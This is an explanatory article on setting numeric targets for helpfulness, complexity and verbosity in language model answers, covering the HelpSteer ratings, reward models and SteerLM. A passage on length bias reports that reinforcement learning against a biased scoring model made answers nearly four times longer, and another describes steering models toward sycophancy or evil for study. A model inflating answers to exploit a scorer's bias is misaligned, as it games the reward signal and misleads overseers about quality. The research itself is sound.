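# Numeric targets for the clarity, helpfulness and level of detail of language model answers

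## What it means to give a language model a number to aim at

A numeric target is the score that a user or developer wants a language model's answer to have on some quality, such as helpfulness, complexity or level of detail. Most people express these preferences in words, by asking for a short answer or an explanation that a child could follow. A number is more precise, at least in theory, and anyone with the same scale can check the result by scoring the answer and comparing that score with the target.

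A user who asks "What is gravity?" and requests helpfulness 4, complexity 1 and verbosity 1 (the amount of detail and wording), on scales from 0 to 4, wants a fully useful answer that is short and in plain language. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used the same question in *HelpSteer*, a set of human ratings from the chip company Nvidia, to show what a complexity setting changes. Their model described a force that pulls things together, keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides when the setting was low, and brought in the curvature of spacetime when it was high. The first answer is better for a beginner, though an expert may want the second. The right length also depends on the reader, since executives and engineers may ask similar questions but need different amounts of detail.

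### From the wish to the measured score

Every system that uses such numbers has the same four parts: a user's wish, a number that represents it, a mechanism that makes the model respond to the number, and a function that scores the answer. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's goal and the finished text as two points in a space with one axis for each attribute, meaning each quality that gets its own score. The error is the distance between the points. The gravity request is the point (4, 1, 1), so an answer that scores (4, 2, 1) misses it by one level of complexity.

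In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled how strongly a model shows a trait by altering its internal activations with an adjustable strength. The strength needed for a given score differed by trait. To get an average score of 60 out of 100 on one model, they needed a strength of about 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.61 for making things up. They therefore had to measure how the model responded to different strengths before they could choose the right one for a requested score.

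The measuring function can also be flawed. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, defined reading difficulty as the mean of four readability formulas, each of which estimates a US school grade. Their easiest band was grades 6 to 8. A single prompt to a commercial model put the text in the right band in 21 to 32 percent of cases. When a program measured existing passages and had a model edit them until they fitted, the figure rose to between 92.5 and 98.8 percent. But the same score guided the edits and determined success, so Zhou and colleagues claim only to control the score. They did not show that people found the texts easier or harder to read.

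The mechanism for reaching a numeric target has to work on a program that writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, the language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything written so far. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. Only a finished answer has a verbosity score, so there is no score yet when the model is choosing its first words. Because of the randomness, one request can also lead to several answers with different scores. Formulas for numeric targets therefore use the expected score, which is the average over the answers a model might give.

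Developers shift these probabilities mainly through training. After a model has learned from a very large body of general text, they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its answers resemble them. To learn which answers people like, developers collect human preference ratings, in which an annotator compares two answers to the same question or scores each one separately. Annotators can't read every answer a model will write, so developers also train a scoring model, which assigns attribute scores to a text in place of a human rater. An ordinary language model prompted to score text can also serve as a scoring model, but researchers usually call the trained kind a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

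A numeric target needs a scoring model whose scores mean the same thing from one question to the next. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model for pairwise comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one question leaves those differences unchanged. As *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out, a 4 on one question may then be no better than a 2 on another, so a request for "a 3" has no stable meaning. The HelpSteer2 scoring model avoids this by learning from absolute ratings. Given a question and an answer, it produces a score for each of five attributes on the annotators' scale from 0 to 4.

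### Three instructions that numbers can carry

Write R(x) for the score of an answer x, and E for the average over the answers a model might give. The oldest instruction is to maximise one score:

maximise E[ R(x) ]

Conventional RLHF has this form. The developer asks for as much of the attribute as possible and never says how much is enough.

With several attributes, a developer can instead maximise a weighted sum of scores:

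maximise E[ w₁R₁(x) + w₂R₂(x) + … + wₘRₘ(x) ]

Each weight w sets how much one attribute counts relative to the others. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added up 0.65 × helpfulness, 0.8 × correctness and 0.45 × coherence, because that mix best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark. Under this sum, gaining a point of correctness is worth losing a point of helpfulness, but not the reverse. Complexity and verbosity are left out, so their weights are effectively zero. A user who dislikes complexity could give it a negative weight, but that only favors less complexity and can't set a target level, such as the 1 in the gravity request. Some attainable answers will also never score highest under any choice of weights.

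A target does have a place for the 1. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, first rescale every score to run from 0 to 1, written R̂, by subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the range. They then minimise the weighted squared distance between the scores and the targets, written τ:

minimise E[ w₁(R̂₁(x) − τ₁)² + w₂(R̂₂(x) − τ₂)² + … + wₘ(R̂ₘ(x) − τₘ)² ]

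Here the user asks for a particular level of each attribute, and overshooting is penalized as much as falling short. On this scale the gravity request becomes 1 for helpfulness and 0.25 each for complexity and verbosity. An answer that scores 4 on helpfulness but 3 on both complexity and verbosity matches the first target exactly and misses the other two by half the scale, so with equal weights its penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A second answer with scores of 3, 1 and 1 misses only the helpfulness target, by a quarter of the scale, so its penalty is just 0.0625. Squaring accounts for much of that gap, because it makes the penalty for a two-level miss four times the penalty for a one-level miss.

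Weights have a different role in this formula, where they determine which misses matter most. If the user cares ten times as much about helpfulness, the second answer's penalty rises to 0.625 and the first answer becomes the better choice. Zhang and colleagues set all their weights to 1.

Calibration is how closely an answer's score matches the score requested. Jin and colleagues asked one model for sycophancy of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 and measured averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions. The average miss is about 3.6 points, which is good calibration. Rank control is a weaker property, requiring only that higher requests produce higher scores. Results of 50, 60, 70 and 80 would have shown rank control, but with an average miss of 15 points. Some requested scores are beyond what a method can produce. Jin and colleagues tested four requested levels for each of seven traits,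 found that 14 to 22 of the 28 requests were achievable, depending on the model, and computed targeting errors only for those.

The reported figures are averages over many answers, a looser standard than the squared-distance formula. For a single attribute, the expected squared miss equals the squared difference between the average score and the target, plus the variance, which measures the spread of the scores around their average. If the target were verbosity 2, a model that gave half its users verbosity 0 and the other half verbosity 4 would meet it on average, but every answer would be two levels off.

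### Grades and preferred levels

Whether a user would want a given target depends on the attribute. Nearly everyone who asks a question wants a more helpful and correct answer, and normally a clearer one too. Verbosity and complexity describe an answer rather than grade it. Under the HelpSteer guidelines, annotators rated verbosity from succinct to wordy and complexity from simple to expert language, and neither end of either scale is better.

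Developers have sometimes treated attributes such as verbosity as if a higher score were always better. For the first HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues set all five attributes to 4 by default when their model answered questions. A year later, with training answers about three times as long, they found that the model did better with complexity and verbosity at 2. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with a plain prompt that described the same scale for every attribute, from completely unsatisfactory at 0 through poor at 1 to excellent at 4. Read literally, a request for verbosity 1 was therefore a request for something poor. A better-worded prompt could probably have done better in the comparison.

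Asking for less than full helpfulness is useful to people who build and study models, though it would seem perverse for a reader. A scoring model can hardly learn to recognize an answer rated 2 if it sees only answers rated 4, so developers need training data of graded quality. Wang and colleagues generated some of the answers for HelpSteer2 by giving a controllable model random attribute settings, to vary the style of what annotators would see. Zhang and colleagues propose using their method to produce training examples at any chosen level. Researchers who study a fault such as sycophancy also need answers that show it to controlled degrees.

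Another reason is that attributes can conflict. If no attainable answer is both fully helpful and very short, somebody has to choose what to give up. Zhang and colleagues define the Pareto front as the set of attainable answers that no other attainable answer beats on one attribute while scoring at least as high on all the others. An answer with helpfulness 3 and correctness 3 is not on the front if the model can produce one with 4 and 3. Answers with 4 and 3 and with 3 and 4 can both be on the front, and the user chooses between them.

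This definition depends on higher scores being better. When Zhang and colleagues plot a front for coherence against complexity, they count extra complexity as a gain. That is a convention, and it would not suit the person who asked about gravity. When a reader prefers a certain level of an attribute, "better" has to mean closer to that level, so each reader has a different front.

### Whether 3 lies halfway between 2 and 4

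The squared distance treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. That is correct on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. Syiem and Velloso (2026) note in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that one could relabel the levels of a five-point rating 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. With those labels, the fourth level is no longer halfway between the third and the fifth.

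The HelpSteer complexity scale looks ordinal in this way, because its descriptions don't make the step from level 2 to level 3 equal to the step from level 3 to level 4. Someone with a high-school education can probably follow an answer at level 2. Level 3 is writing that a university student of the subject could produce, and level 4 is the professional language of a lawyer or an engineer.

Averages have the same problem. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) gives an example in which one judge disagrees with a statement (2 on a 4-point scale) and another strongly agrees (4). Their average is 3, "agree", which is neither judge's opinion. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proved that averaging ratings can reverse a true preference, even when the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose an annotator rounds up to the next whole number. One system writes two answers worth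 2.0 each to the annotator, and another writes answers worth 1.1 and 2.1. The first system is better on average, 2.0 against 1.6, but its ratings are 2 and 2, which average 2, while the second system's are 2 and 3, which average 2.5. Such reversals happen only when two systems are similar in quality, which is common when a new method improves slightly on an old one.

Builders of scoring models know this and often assume equal steps anyway. Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 attributes ordinal when they measure how well annotators agree, but then train the scoring model to minimise squared error, which treats the steps as equal. The main alternative is ordinal regression, which places each answer on a hidden continuous line and learns the thresholds that divide the line into levels, so levels can differ in width. Afsharrad and colleagues apply this to graded comparisons between answers,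 and *WildReward* (2026) applies it to users' reactions sorted into four levels. The final score can still assume equal steps. *WildReward* adds 1 to the sum of the probabilities that the answer exceeds levels 1, 2 and 3, which gives the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

Statisticians have argued for nearly a century about whether ratings can be treated as an interval scale. Syiem and Velloso report that some researchers defend doing so for the combined score of many questionnaire items, but most agree that it is wrong for a single item. Each HelpSteer attribute is a single item, so this objection applies to it.

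How much the spacing between levels matters depends on how a numeric target is tested. Counting exact hits needs no assumption about spacing, but it treats a miss of one level like a miss of four. Relabelling the levels without changing their order leaves rank control the same but can change calibration error, which depends on how far apart the levels are. Calibration error is most reliable for something like a word count, where a difference of 50 words is the same size anywhere on the scale. For a rated attribute such as complexity, an error of "half a level" is less precise than it looks, because the levels may not be evenly spaced.

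## The HelpSteer ratings of five attributes from 0 to 4

For HelpSteer (November 2023) and HelpSteer2 (June 2024), Nvidia had people rate models' answers to prompts on five attributes, each with a whole number from 0 to 4. Most human preference datasets at the time recorded only which of two answers an annotator preferred. Wang and colleagues worried that a model trained on such choices could learn to write long answers without learning what made the good ones useful. They had already tried Open Assistant, a volunteer project with scores for quality, creativity and humor, but some of its answers were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. The HelpSteer attributes relate more closely to those faults than Open Assistant's do.

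### The five scales

Annotators for both datasets worked from almost the same definitions.

| Attribute | What the annotator judges | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses the essence of the request | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and nothing requested is missing | All wrong, or the task not attempted | Nothing false, nothing necessary left out |
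| Coherence | Whether the answer is consistent and easy to follow | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | How advanced the vocabulary and sentences are | Language that children understand | The professional language of an expert |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed the answer is, given the prompt | As short as it can be | Particularly long, wordy or detailed |

In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, clarity shares a scale with coherence, labelled "Coherence/Clarity". An answer scores 4 on it if it is free of contradictions and easy to follow. But whether someone can follow an answer also depends on its vocabulary, which annotators score under complexity. A specialist's account of gravity could score 4 on both scales and be clear to a physicist but not to a ten-year-old. Anyone who wants a clear answer therefore has to set both a high coherence and a complexity that suits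 the reader.

The complexity attribute is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe it as an answer's intellectual depth and ask whether writing the answer takes expertise, but their annotators mostly had to judge it by vocabulary and sentence structure. An answer that explains a deep idea in plain words would be complex by the description but simple by its wording. Many people who ask for low complexity want that kind of answer.

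The verbosity rating depends on the question as well as the answer. One example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines is a prompt with a paragraph about a pop song and a yes-or-no question about whether the paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness. An eight-word sentence with the same content gets 2 for verbosity, meaning average length, and 3 for helpfulness. A target of verbosity 2 can therefore mean eight words for one question and several paragraphs for another, so no fixed word count can replace it.

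Another training example, from the first HelpSteer, asks for a two-sentence summary of a text about blue light. An answer that merely copies the opening sentence gets 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness, so a perfectly clear answer can be useless. Two good summaries get identical scores except on complexity, where one gets a 3 and the other a 2. By the written definition, a 3 means that an average adult from outside the field could not have written the answer, which is hard to believe of two plain sentences about computer screens. If the official example is debatable, annotators were bound to disagree about harder cases.

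### Two rounds of rating

The first HelpSteer dataset began with 10,459 prompts. The data annotation company Scale AI wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. An Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States scored the answers after taking an English test and completing a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. After the weaker annotations were removed, 37,120 rated responses remained. Only one annotator scored each response, so agreement between annotators could not be calculated.

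Wang and colleagues put much more effort into rating each answer for HelpSteer2. About 1,000 annotators, again all in the United States, rated 21,362 responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Most prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. At least three annotators rated every response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The average was 3.41 annotators per response, so roughly a fifth of the responses must have needed the extra two.

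Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Scale AI removed annotators it did not trust or whose ratings consistently differed from the others'. If the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than 2 points, both answers were removed, which eliminated about 10 percent of the samples. Over the whole project, Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations.

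### How far the annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between their scores) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two annotators always give the same score and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance, that is, if each gave out the same scores but to answers at random. Because differences between scores are squared, a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1.

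| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The improvements included clearer rules for edge cases, such as whether coherence ratings should depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and the removal of outlying ratings and unreliable annotators. The last step, dropping prompts with widely differing helpfulness scores, made almost no difference to complexity and verbosity, which is unsurprising because it used only the helpfulness scores.

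These figures make the annotators seem much worse at judging coherence than helpfulness, partly because coherence scores vary less. Helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.27 levels, while coherence scores average 3.64 out of 4 and have a standard deviation of only 0.65. A rough calculation from the standard deviations and kappas suggests that two annotators typically differ by between 0.7 and 1 level on each of the five attributes. This disagreement is well below the differences in helpfulness among the answers, but at least as large as the differences in coherence, so it hides much of the real variation in coherence.

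Under the guidelines, a request for "coherence 3" is a request for an answer with one or two confusing places. In the data, the score is an average of three ratings, which could be three 3s, or a 4, a 3 and a 2, or two 4s and a 1. The last set could stay in the dataset despite its 3-point difference, because the rule about differences of more than 2 points applied only to helpfulness. A 3 is best understood as a prediction that a group of readers would, on average, mark the answer down a little, though a single user could easily rate it 4 or 2.

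Averaging makes the scores more dependable. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two annotators, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings:

reliability = nκ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)κ)

With three ratings, coherence and complexity both rise from 0.43 to about 0.69, verbosity from 0.55 to 0.78 and helpfulness from 0.79 to 0.92. These numbers are good enough for a developer who checks targets over thousands of answers, but they are somewhat inflated because the three ratings were the ones that agreed most.

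Selecting ratings this way raises agreement even if the ratings are random. If five people picked scores from 0 to 4 at random, at least three would land within one level of each other 89 percent of the time. Discarding the other two ratings removes careless mistakes, but also sincere differences in preference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of personal preference, and say they chose the 2-point limit as a compromise. For a new user, the initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness is probably a better guide than the final 0.791.

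The best argument for the filtering is that it produces better scoring models, though the gain is small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released direct comparisons between the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt, on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Kappa for the raw comparisons was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar judgments and dropped the prompts with the widest disagreement, and to 0.878 when they also excluded ties. Their scoring model picked the better answer 93.7 percent of the time on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known winner, compared with 92.7 percent when the disputed prompts were restored and 92.3 percent when every judgment was included. Every pair in the benchmark has an agreed winner, so the test can't show that the dissenting annotators were wrong about their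 own preferences.

### Why some combinations hardly occur

A user can ask for any of the 3,125 combinations of five scores from 0 to 4, but many of them barely appear in the data because other scores are correlated with helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Attribute | Average score, HelpSteer | Average score, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
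|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, so they are nearly the same attribute. If the relationship is roughly linear, answers with correctness 1 have an average helpfulness of about 1 and seldom stray far from it. Anyone who requests correctness 1 and helpfulness 4 from a model trained on these ratings is therefore asking for a combination that almost never occurs in them. The correlation is high mostly because wrong answers are rarely useful. The definitions also overlap, because an answer loses points for correctness if it leaves out something the user requested. And the same annotator gave all five scores, so a good overall impression may have raised several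 of them.

The overlap also affects Wang and colleagues' claim that the other four attributes in the first HelpSteer give a comprehensive account of helpfulness. They based this on their calculation that the four together explain 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness. But correctness alone explains 72.7 percent, the square of its correlation with helpfulness, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing.

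Other combinations are rare because of the models that wrote the answers. The models used for HelpSteer2 were good enough that a coherence rating of 1 is about four standard deviations below the average. A complexity rating of 4, which means expert language, is more than three standard deviations above the average for complexity. Nvidia could have filled these gaps by collecting different answers, but this would not have helped much with the shortage of useful but incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues warn that the imbalance could make a model do well on some combinations of attributes and badly on others.

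Verbosity and helpfulness are almost uncorrelated in HelpSteer2, which helps with numeric targets because the data contain useful answers at many lengths. In the first HelpSteer, longer answers tended to be more helpful, perhaps because many of the short ones left something out. The gravity request for helpfulness 4, complexity 1 and verbosity 1 is well within the range of the data, since each score is within about 1.3 standard deviations of the average and neither complexity nor verbosity is strongly correlated with helpfulness.

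### How a scoring model learns five outputs

The starting point for one version of the HelpSteer2 scoring model was Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta. A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next token. Wang and colleagues took this list, written h, at the end of the answer, when the model has processed both the prompt and the whole response. They then added a small layer that calculates five scores from it:

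ŝₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ, for k = 1 to 5

Here ŝₖ is the predicted score for attribute k. The weights wₖ say how much each number in h counts towards that attribute, and bₖ is a constant. At first the predictions are meaningless. Training compares them with the human scores sₖ and adjusts both the new layer and the language model underneath to reduce the squared error:

error = (ŝ₁ − s₁)² + (ŝ₂ − s₂)² + … + (ŝ₅ − s₅)²

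If the annotators gave an answer a helpfulness of 4 and the model predicts 2.5, that attribute adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the error. Training makes two passes through the data. Once trained, the model can score an answer with about as much computing as it takes to generate one token.

If half the annotators give similar answers a 2 and the other half give them a 4, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 3. The more the ratings disagree for reasons that the text doesn't reveal, the closer the predictions stay to the overall average. Predicted coherence is therefore likely to cluster around 3.6, and a model will seldom predict the lowest scores.

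Rating quality mattered more than quantity. Using the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues reached 88.8 percent on RewardBench with HelpSteer2 but only 66.1 percent with the first HelpSteer, which has many more rated responses. Their score for each answer on the benchmark was a weighted sum of all five outputs, with a weight of −0.4 for verbosity. If two answers had the same scores on everything else, the less verbose one was more likely to win.

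RewardBench tests only ranking, so a good result is weak evidence of calibration. A scoring model that added one point to every answer's complexity score would still rank the answers in the same order. Developers can also use a scoring model's scores as labels when they train a language model to follow numeric requests.

### From scores to comparisons

After HelpSteer2, Nvidia moved away from absolute scores in its published ratings, partly because five levels are too coarse to record small differences that annotators notice when they compare answers. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of pairs with the same helpfulness score.

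Training on the separate attributes also did little to improve overall accuracy. A scoring model trained on helpfulness alone reached 93.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 percent for one trained on all five attributes. A model trained only on comparisons reached 92.7 percent. Training on helpfulness scores first and comparisons afterwards worked better than either alone, at 93.7 percent, so the two kinds of rating seem to contain different information.

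However, comparisons alone can't support a numeric target. The best comparison-trained model gave the benchmark's answers scores between −33.5 and about 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a model trained on the 0-to-4 ratings when filtering data by a fixed threshold.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents 40,476 comparisons, each with short written reasons. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions and included people with science degrees, software engineers and fluent speakers of other languages. The annotators still scored each answer on the five attributes, now from 1 to 5, but the release consists of the comparisons. Old targets can't be reused unchanged, because "complexity 2" meant high-school level in HelpSteer2 and means elementary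 or middle-school level here.

The new guidelines treat verbosity and complexity as descriptions of an answer. In most cases neither should affect which answer annotators prefer, though if two answers are tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. If an answer is needlessly technical for an average adult, they should mark it down for coherence and clarity. The clarity score therefore includes part of complexity, which brings it closer to what most people mean by "clear" but makes clarity and complexity harder to set independently.

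Nvidia also began to collect written feedback. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 annotators wrote comments on how helpful an answer was and used them to edit it. In a comment, annotators can specify which paragraph to cut instead of only giving the answer a verbosity score of 4.

### Length bias

A preference for longer answers is a bias only if the extra length adds nothing. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the winning answers were on average 8.7 percent longer than the losing ones for general prompts, 10.6 percent longer for science, 19.4 percent longer for code and 3.6 percent longer for prompts in languages other than English. Some of this preference is surely legitimate, because a fuller answer often has more of what the user needs. But annotators were told to ignore verbosity in most cases, and 31.2 percent of their written reasons still contain words about length or detail.

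RM-Bench, a newer benchmark, separates length from quality. Its chat questions pair a correct answer with a copy that contains a deliberate error, sometimes only one word, and the answers come in concise and verbose versions. Wang and colleagues trained one scoring model on their English comparisons and another on the multilingual ones. When both answers were concise, the English model scored the correct one higher 84.6 percent of the time. When the wrong answer was verbose, that fell to 59.8 percent, not far above chance. The multilingual model fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 percent. Both started from the same model, so the difference must come from the ratings, most likely from the larger length gap in the English data.

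Training a language model against such a scoring model magnifies the bias. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B to give answers that the English scoring model rated highly. The gap in the human choices had been 9 to 19 percent, but the average answer on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, became nearly four times as long, growing from 1,828 to 6,920 characters. With the multilingual scoring model, the average length barely changed.

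One prompt asked for a folk melody in ABC notation, which writes music as letters. The model trained with the English scores explained the notation, wrote the tune, explained each line of it, recommended software and ended with tips for composers. Wang and colleagues argue that readers can skip what they don't need more easily than they can ask for what is missing, and that beginners may like the explanations. But they also say that some of the material may be useless to real users, and that future models should adapt to what each person already knows. One way to ask for only the tune would be to request verbosity 1.

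Model judges can also favor longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge for MT Bench, scored the long-winded model at 9.24 out of 10, the multilingual-trained one at 8.81 and the original at 8.29. The long answers may have been better, but it is hard to know how much of the lead came from length alone. The AlpacaEval benchmark also uses a GPT-4 judge, and its developers added a statistical correction because the judge favored longer answers.

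### Whether a model can replace the human rater

In 2023, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia chose not to use GPT-4 for the HelpSteer ratings because nobody had properly established its biases and because OpenAI's terms restricted the use of its output to train competing models. Later results gave some support to their concern about bias. In research from 2023, the order of two answers could bias the verdicts of GPT-4 and Claude in 25 to 75 percent of cases. Among the human annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won only 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. Current models may well do better than those tested in 2023.

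A scoring model can agree with a model judge because the two have similar preferences. Wang and colleagues compared their best scoring model with a rival whose training data included GPT-4 judgments. On test questions where people had decided the right answer, the two were within 2.2 percentage points of each other. Where GPT-4 had decided it, the rival led by 10.8 to 19.2 points. The rival's higher combined score may therefore show that it learned to choose as GPT-4 does, not that it was better at recognizing good answers.

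By 2025 RewardBench had become a poor test. The best models scored above 95 percent, and Wang and colleagues point out that the correct and incorrect answers to its mathematics questions were formatted differently, so a model could choose correctly from the formatting alone. They switched to RM-Bench and to JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The best previous scoring models had reached 70.1 percent on RM-Bench and 64.3 percent on JudgeBench. With the new comparisons, one model reached 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and another reached 73.7 percent on JudgeBench.

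Judges that write a critique before giving a score did better still. Averaging over 32 attempts gave the best results, 85.5 percent on RM-Bench and 78.6 percent on JudgeBench, but even a single attempt takes over a hundred times the computing of an ordinary scoring model. The method also depended on a model that had learned to reason. Without one, accuracy on JudgeBench was 53.4 percent, barely above chance.

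A scoring model can also do badly on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with its competence. Wang and colleagues asked their code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A model trained only on those ratings got just 54.8 percent of JudgeBench's coding questions right, probably because JudgeBench counts only correctness. The annotators' standard may be better for a programmer who has to maintain the code.

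All of these benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. A numeric target needs a judge that can also tell a complexity of 2 from a complexity of 3, and the only way to check that is to compare its scores with human ratings on the same scale. This check is less precise for coherence and complexity, because human raters agree only moderately on them, even in the carefully filtered HelpSteer2 data.

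## SteerLM and scores written into the training text

Nvidia published the SteerLM training method in October 2023, a month before the first HelpSteer dataset. A scoring model scores each answer, and developers put those scores into the training text just before the answer. The language model learns what kind of answer tends to follow which scores. A user can then enter the scores they want, and the model continues with an answer of that kind.

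Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed SteerLM as an alternative to RLHF, which is complicated to run and fixes the balance between attributes before users see the model. SteerLM needs only ordinary fine-tuning. It can learn from poor answers because their low scores mark them as poor, and the trained model can write low-scoring text on request, for example for a rude character in a video game.

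### From ratings to requests in four steps

The first step is to train a scoring model on rated answers. Dong and colleagues used the Open Assistant ratings, kept seven of the 13 attributes and converted each score to a whole number from 0 to 9. Their scoring model was a language model that read a question and an answer and wrote the scores as text. When Wang and colleagues applied SteerLM to the HelpSteer ratings, they found that a scoring model with one numerical output per attribute worked better.

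Next, the scoring model labels a larger set of conversations. This let Dong and colleagues add 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that has comparisons but no attribute scores. They also replaced the human scores in Open Assistant with predicted ones, because annotators differ in strictness and a single model applies one standard. Predicted scores raised the trained model's total on 80 questions, as judged by GPT-4, from 98.1 to 102.7 percent of ChatGPT 3.5's.

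In the third step, developers fine-tune a fresh copy of the language model on the labelled conversations. With the nine labels that Wang and colleagues used, an example might look like this:

| Part of the training text | Content | Does the model learn to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is gravity? | No |
| Label | quality:4, toxicity:0, humor:0, creativity:0, helpfulness:4, correctness:4, coherence:4, complexity:1, verbosity:1 | No |
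| Answer | Gravity is the pull between objects. It keeps the planets in orbit around the sun. | Yes |

The fourth step fine-tunes the model again, this time on its own answers. Dong and colleagues requested quality 9 together with many combinations of the other scores, then had the scoring model rate the answers. They labeled each answer with its measured scores, even where these differed from the request. If a request for humor 9 led to an answer that scored 4, the model would be trained on it as an example of humor 4. The extra round added only half a percentage point, and Wang and colleagues left it out.

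Much of the gain in quality came from the labels. A model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without labels got 79.7 percent of ChatGPT 3.5's score, and adding the human scores as labels raised this to 96.2 percent. Without labels, a model has to imitate good and bad answers alike. GPT-4, which judged the answers, favored long ones, and this may have raised the final model's score because its answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. However, 12 human volunteers also ranked the final model first of three.

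### Association without enforcement

The fine-tuning in the third step minimises this quantity:

loss = −E[ log P(y₁ | v, x) + log P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) + … ]

Here x is the question, v is the label, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer in the dataset, and E is the average over the dataset. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the tokens in the dataset's answer. The model doesn't generate its own answers during this step, so the loss can't penalize answers that don't match a request, such as a long answer when the request is for verbosity 1.

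The model learns to associate a label with text only where the label helps to predict the text. A verbosity label helps after "What is gravity?", which people answer at many lengths, but much less after a request for the capital of France. A label that hardly varies, such as coherence in the HelpSteer2 data, gives the model little to learn from.

A model can also associate a score with behavior that the user didn't intend. When Dong and colleagues asked their model to tell a joke, it told one with humor set to 9, but with humor at 6 or lower it replied that it didn't know any jokes. Answers with low humor scores presumably contained few jokes, so the model followed the score instead of the request. Dong and colleagues see this as useful for a formal chatbot, but it is a failure for a user who wanted a mild joke.

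The toxicity test in the original SteerLM paper comes closest to checking several target levels. It used 100 provocative prompts and scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier.

| Requested toxicity (0 to 9) | Average measured toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Each higher request produced more toxicity, showing rank control. However, the maximum request raised average toxicity by only 0.04, and more than half of that increase came from the first step. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) credits SteerLM with "excellent calibration", but these results don't support that. The test can't measure calibration because the classifier's scale differs from the training scale.

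SteerLM also trains a model on answers that people and other models wrote, which may pull the model away from its own way of writing. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and produced answers with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned them low probability. That version differed from Nvidia's, though, and Wang and colleagues measured a lower perplexity with labels (2.9) than without (8.2).

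### Why length moved more than complexity

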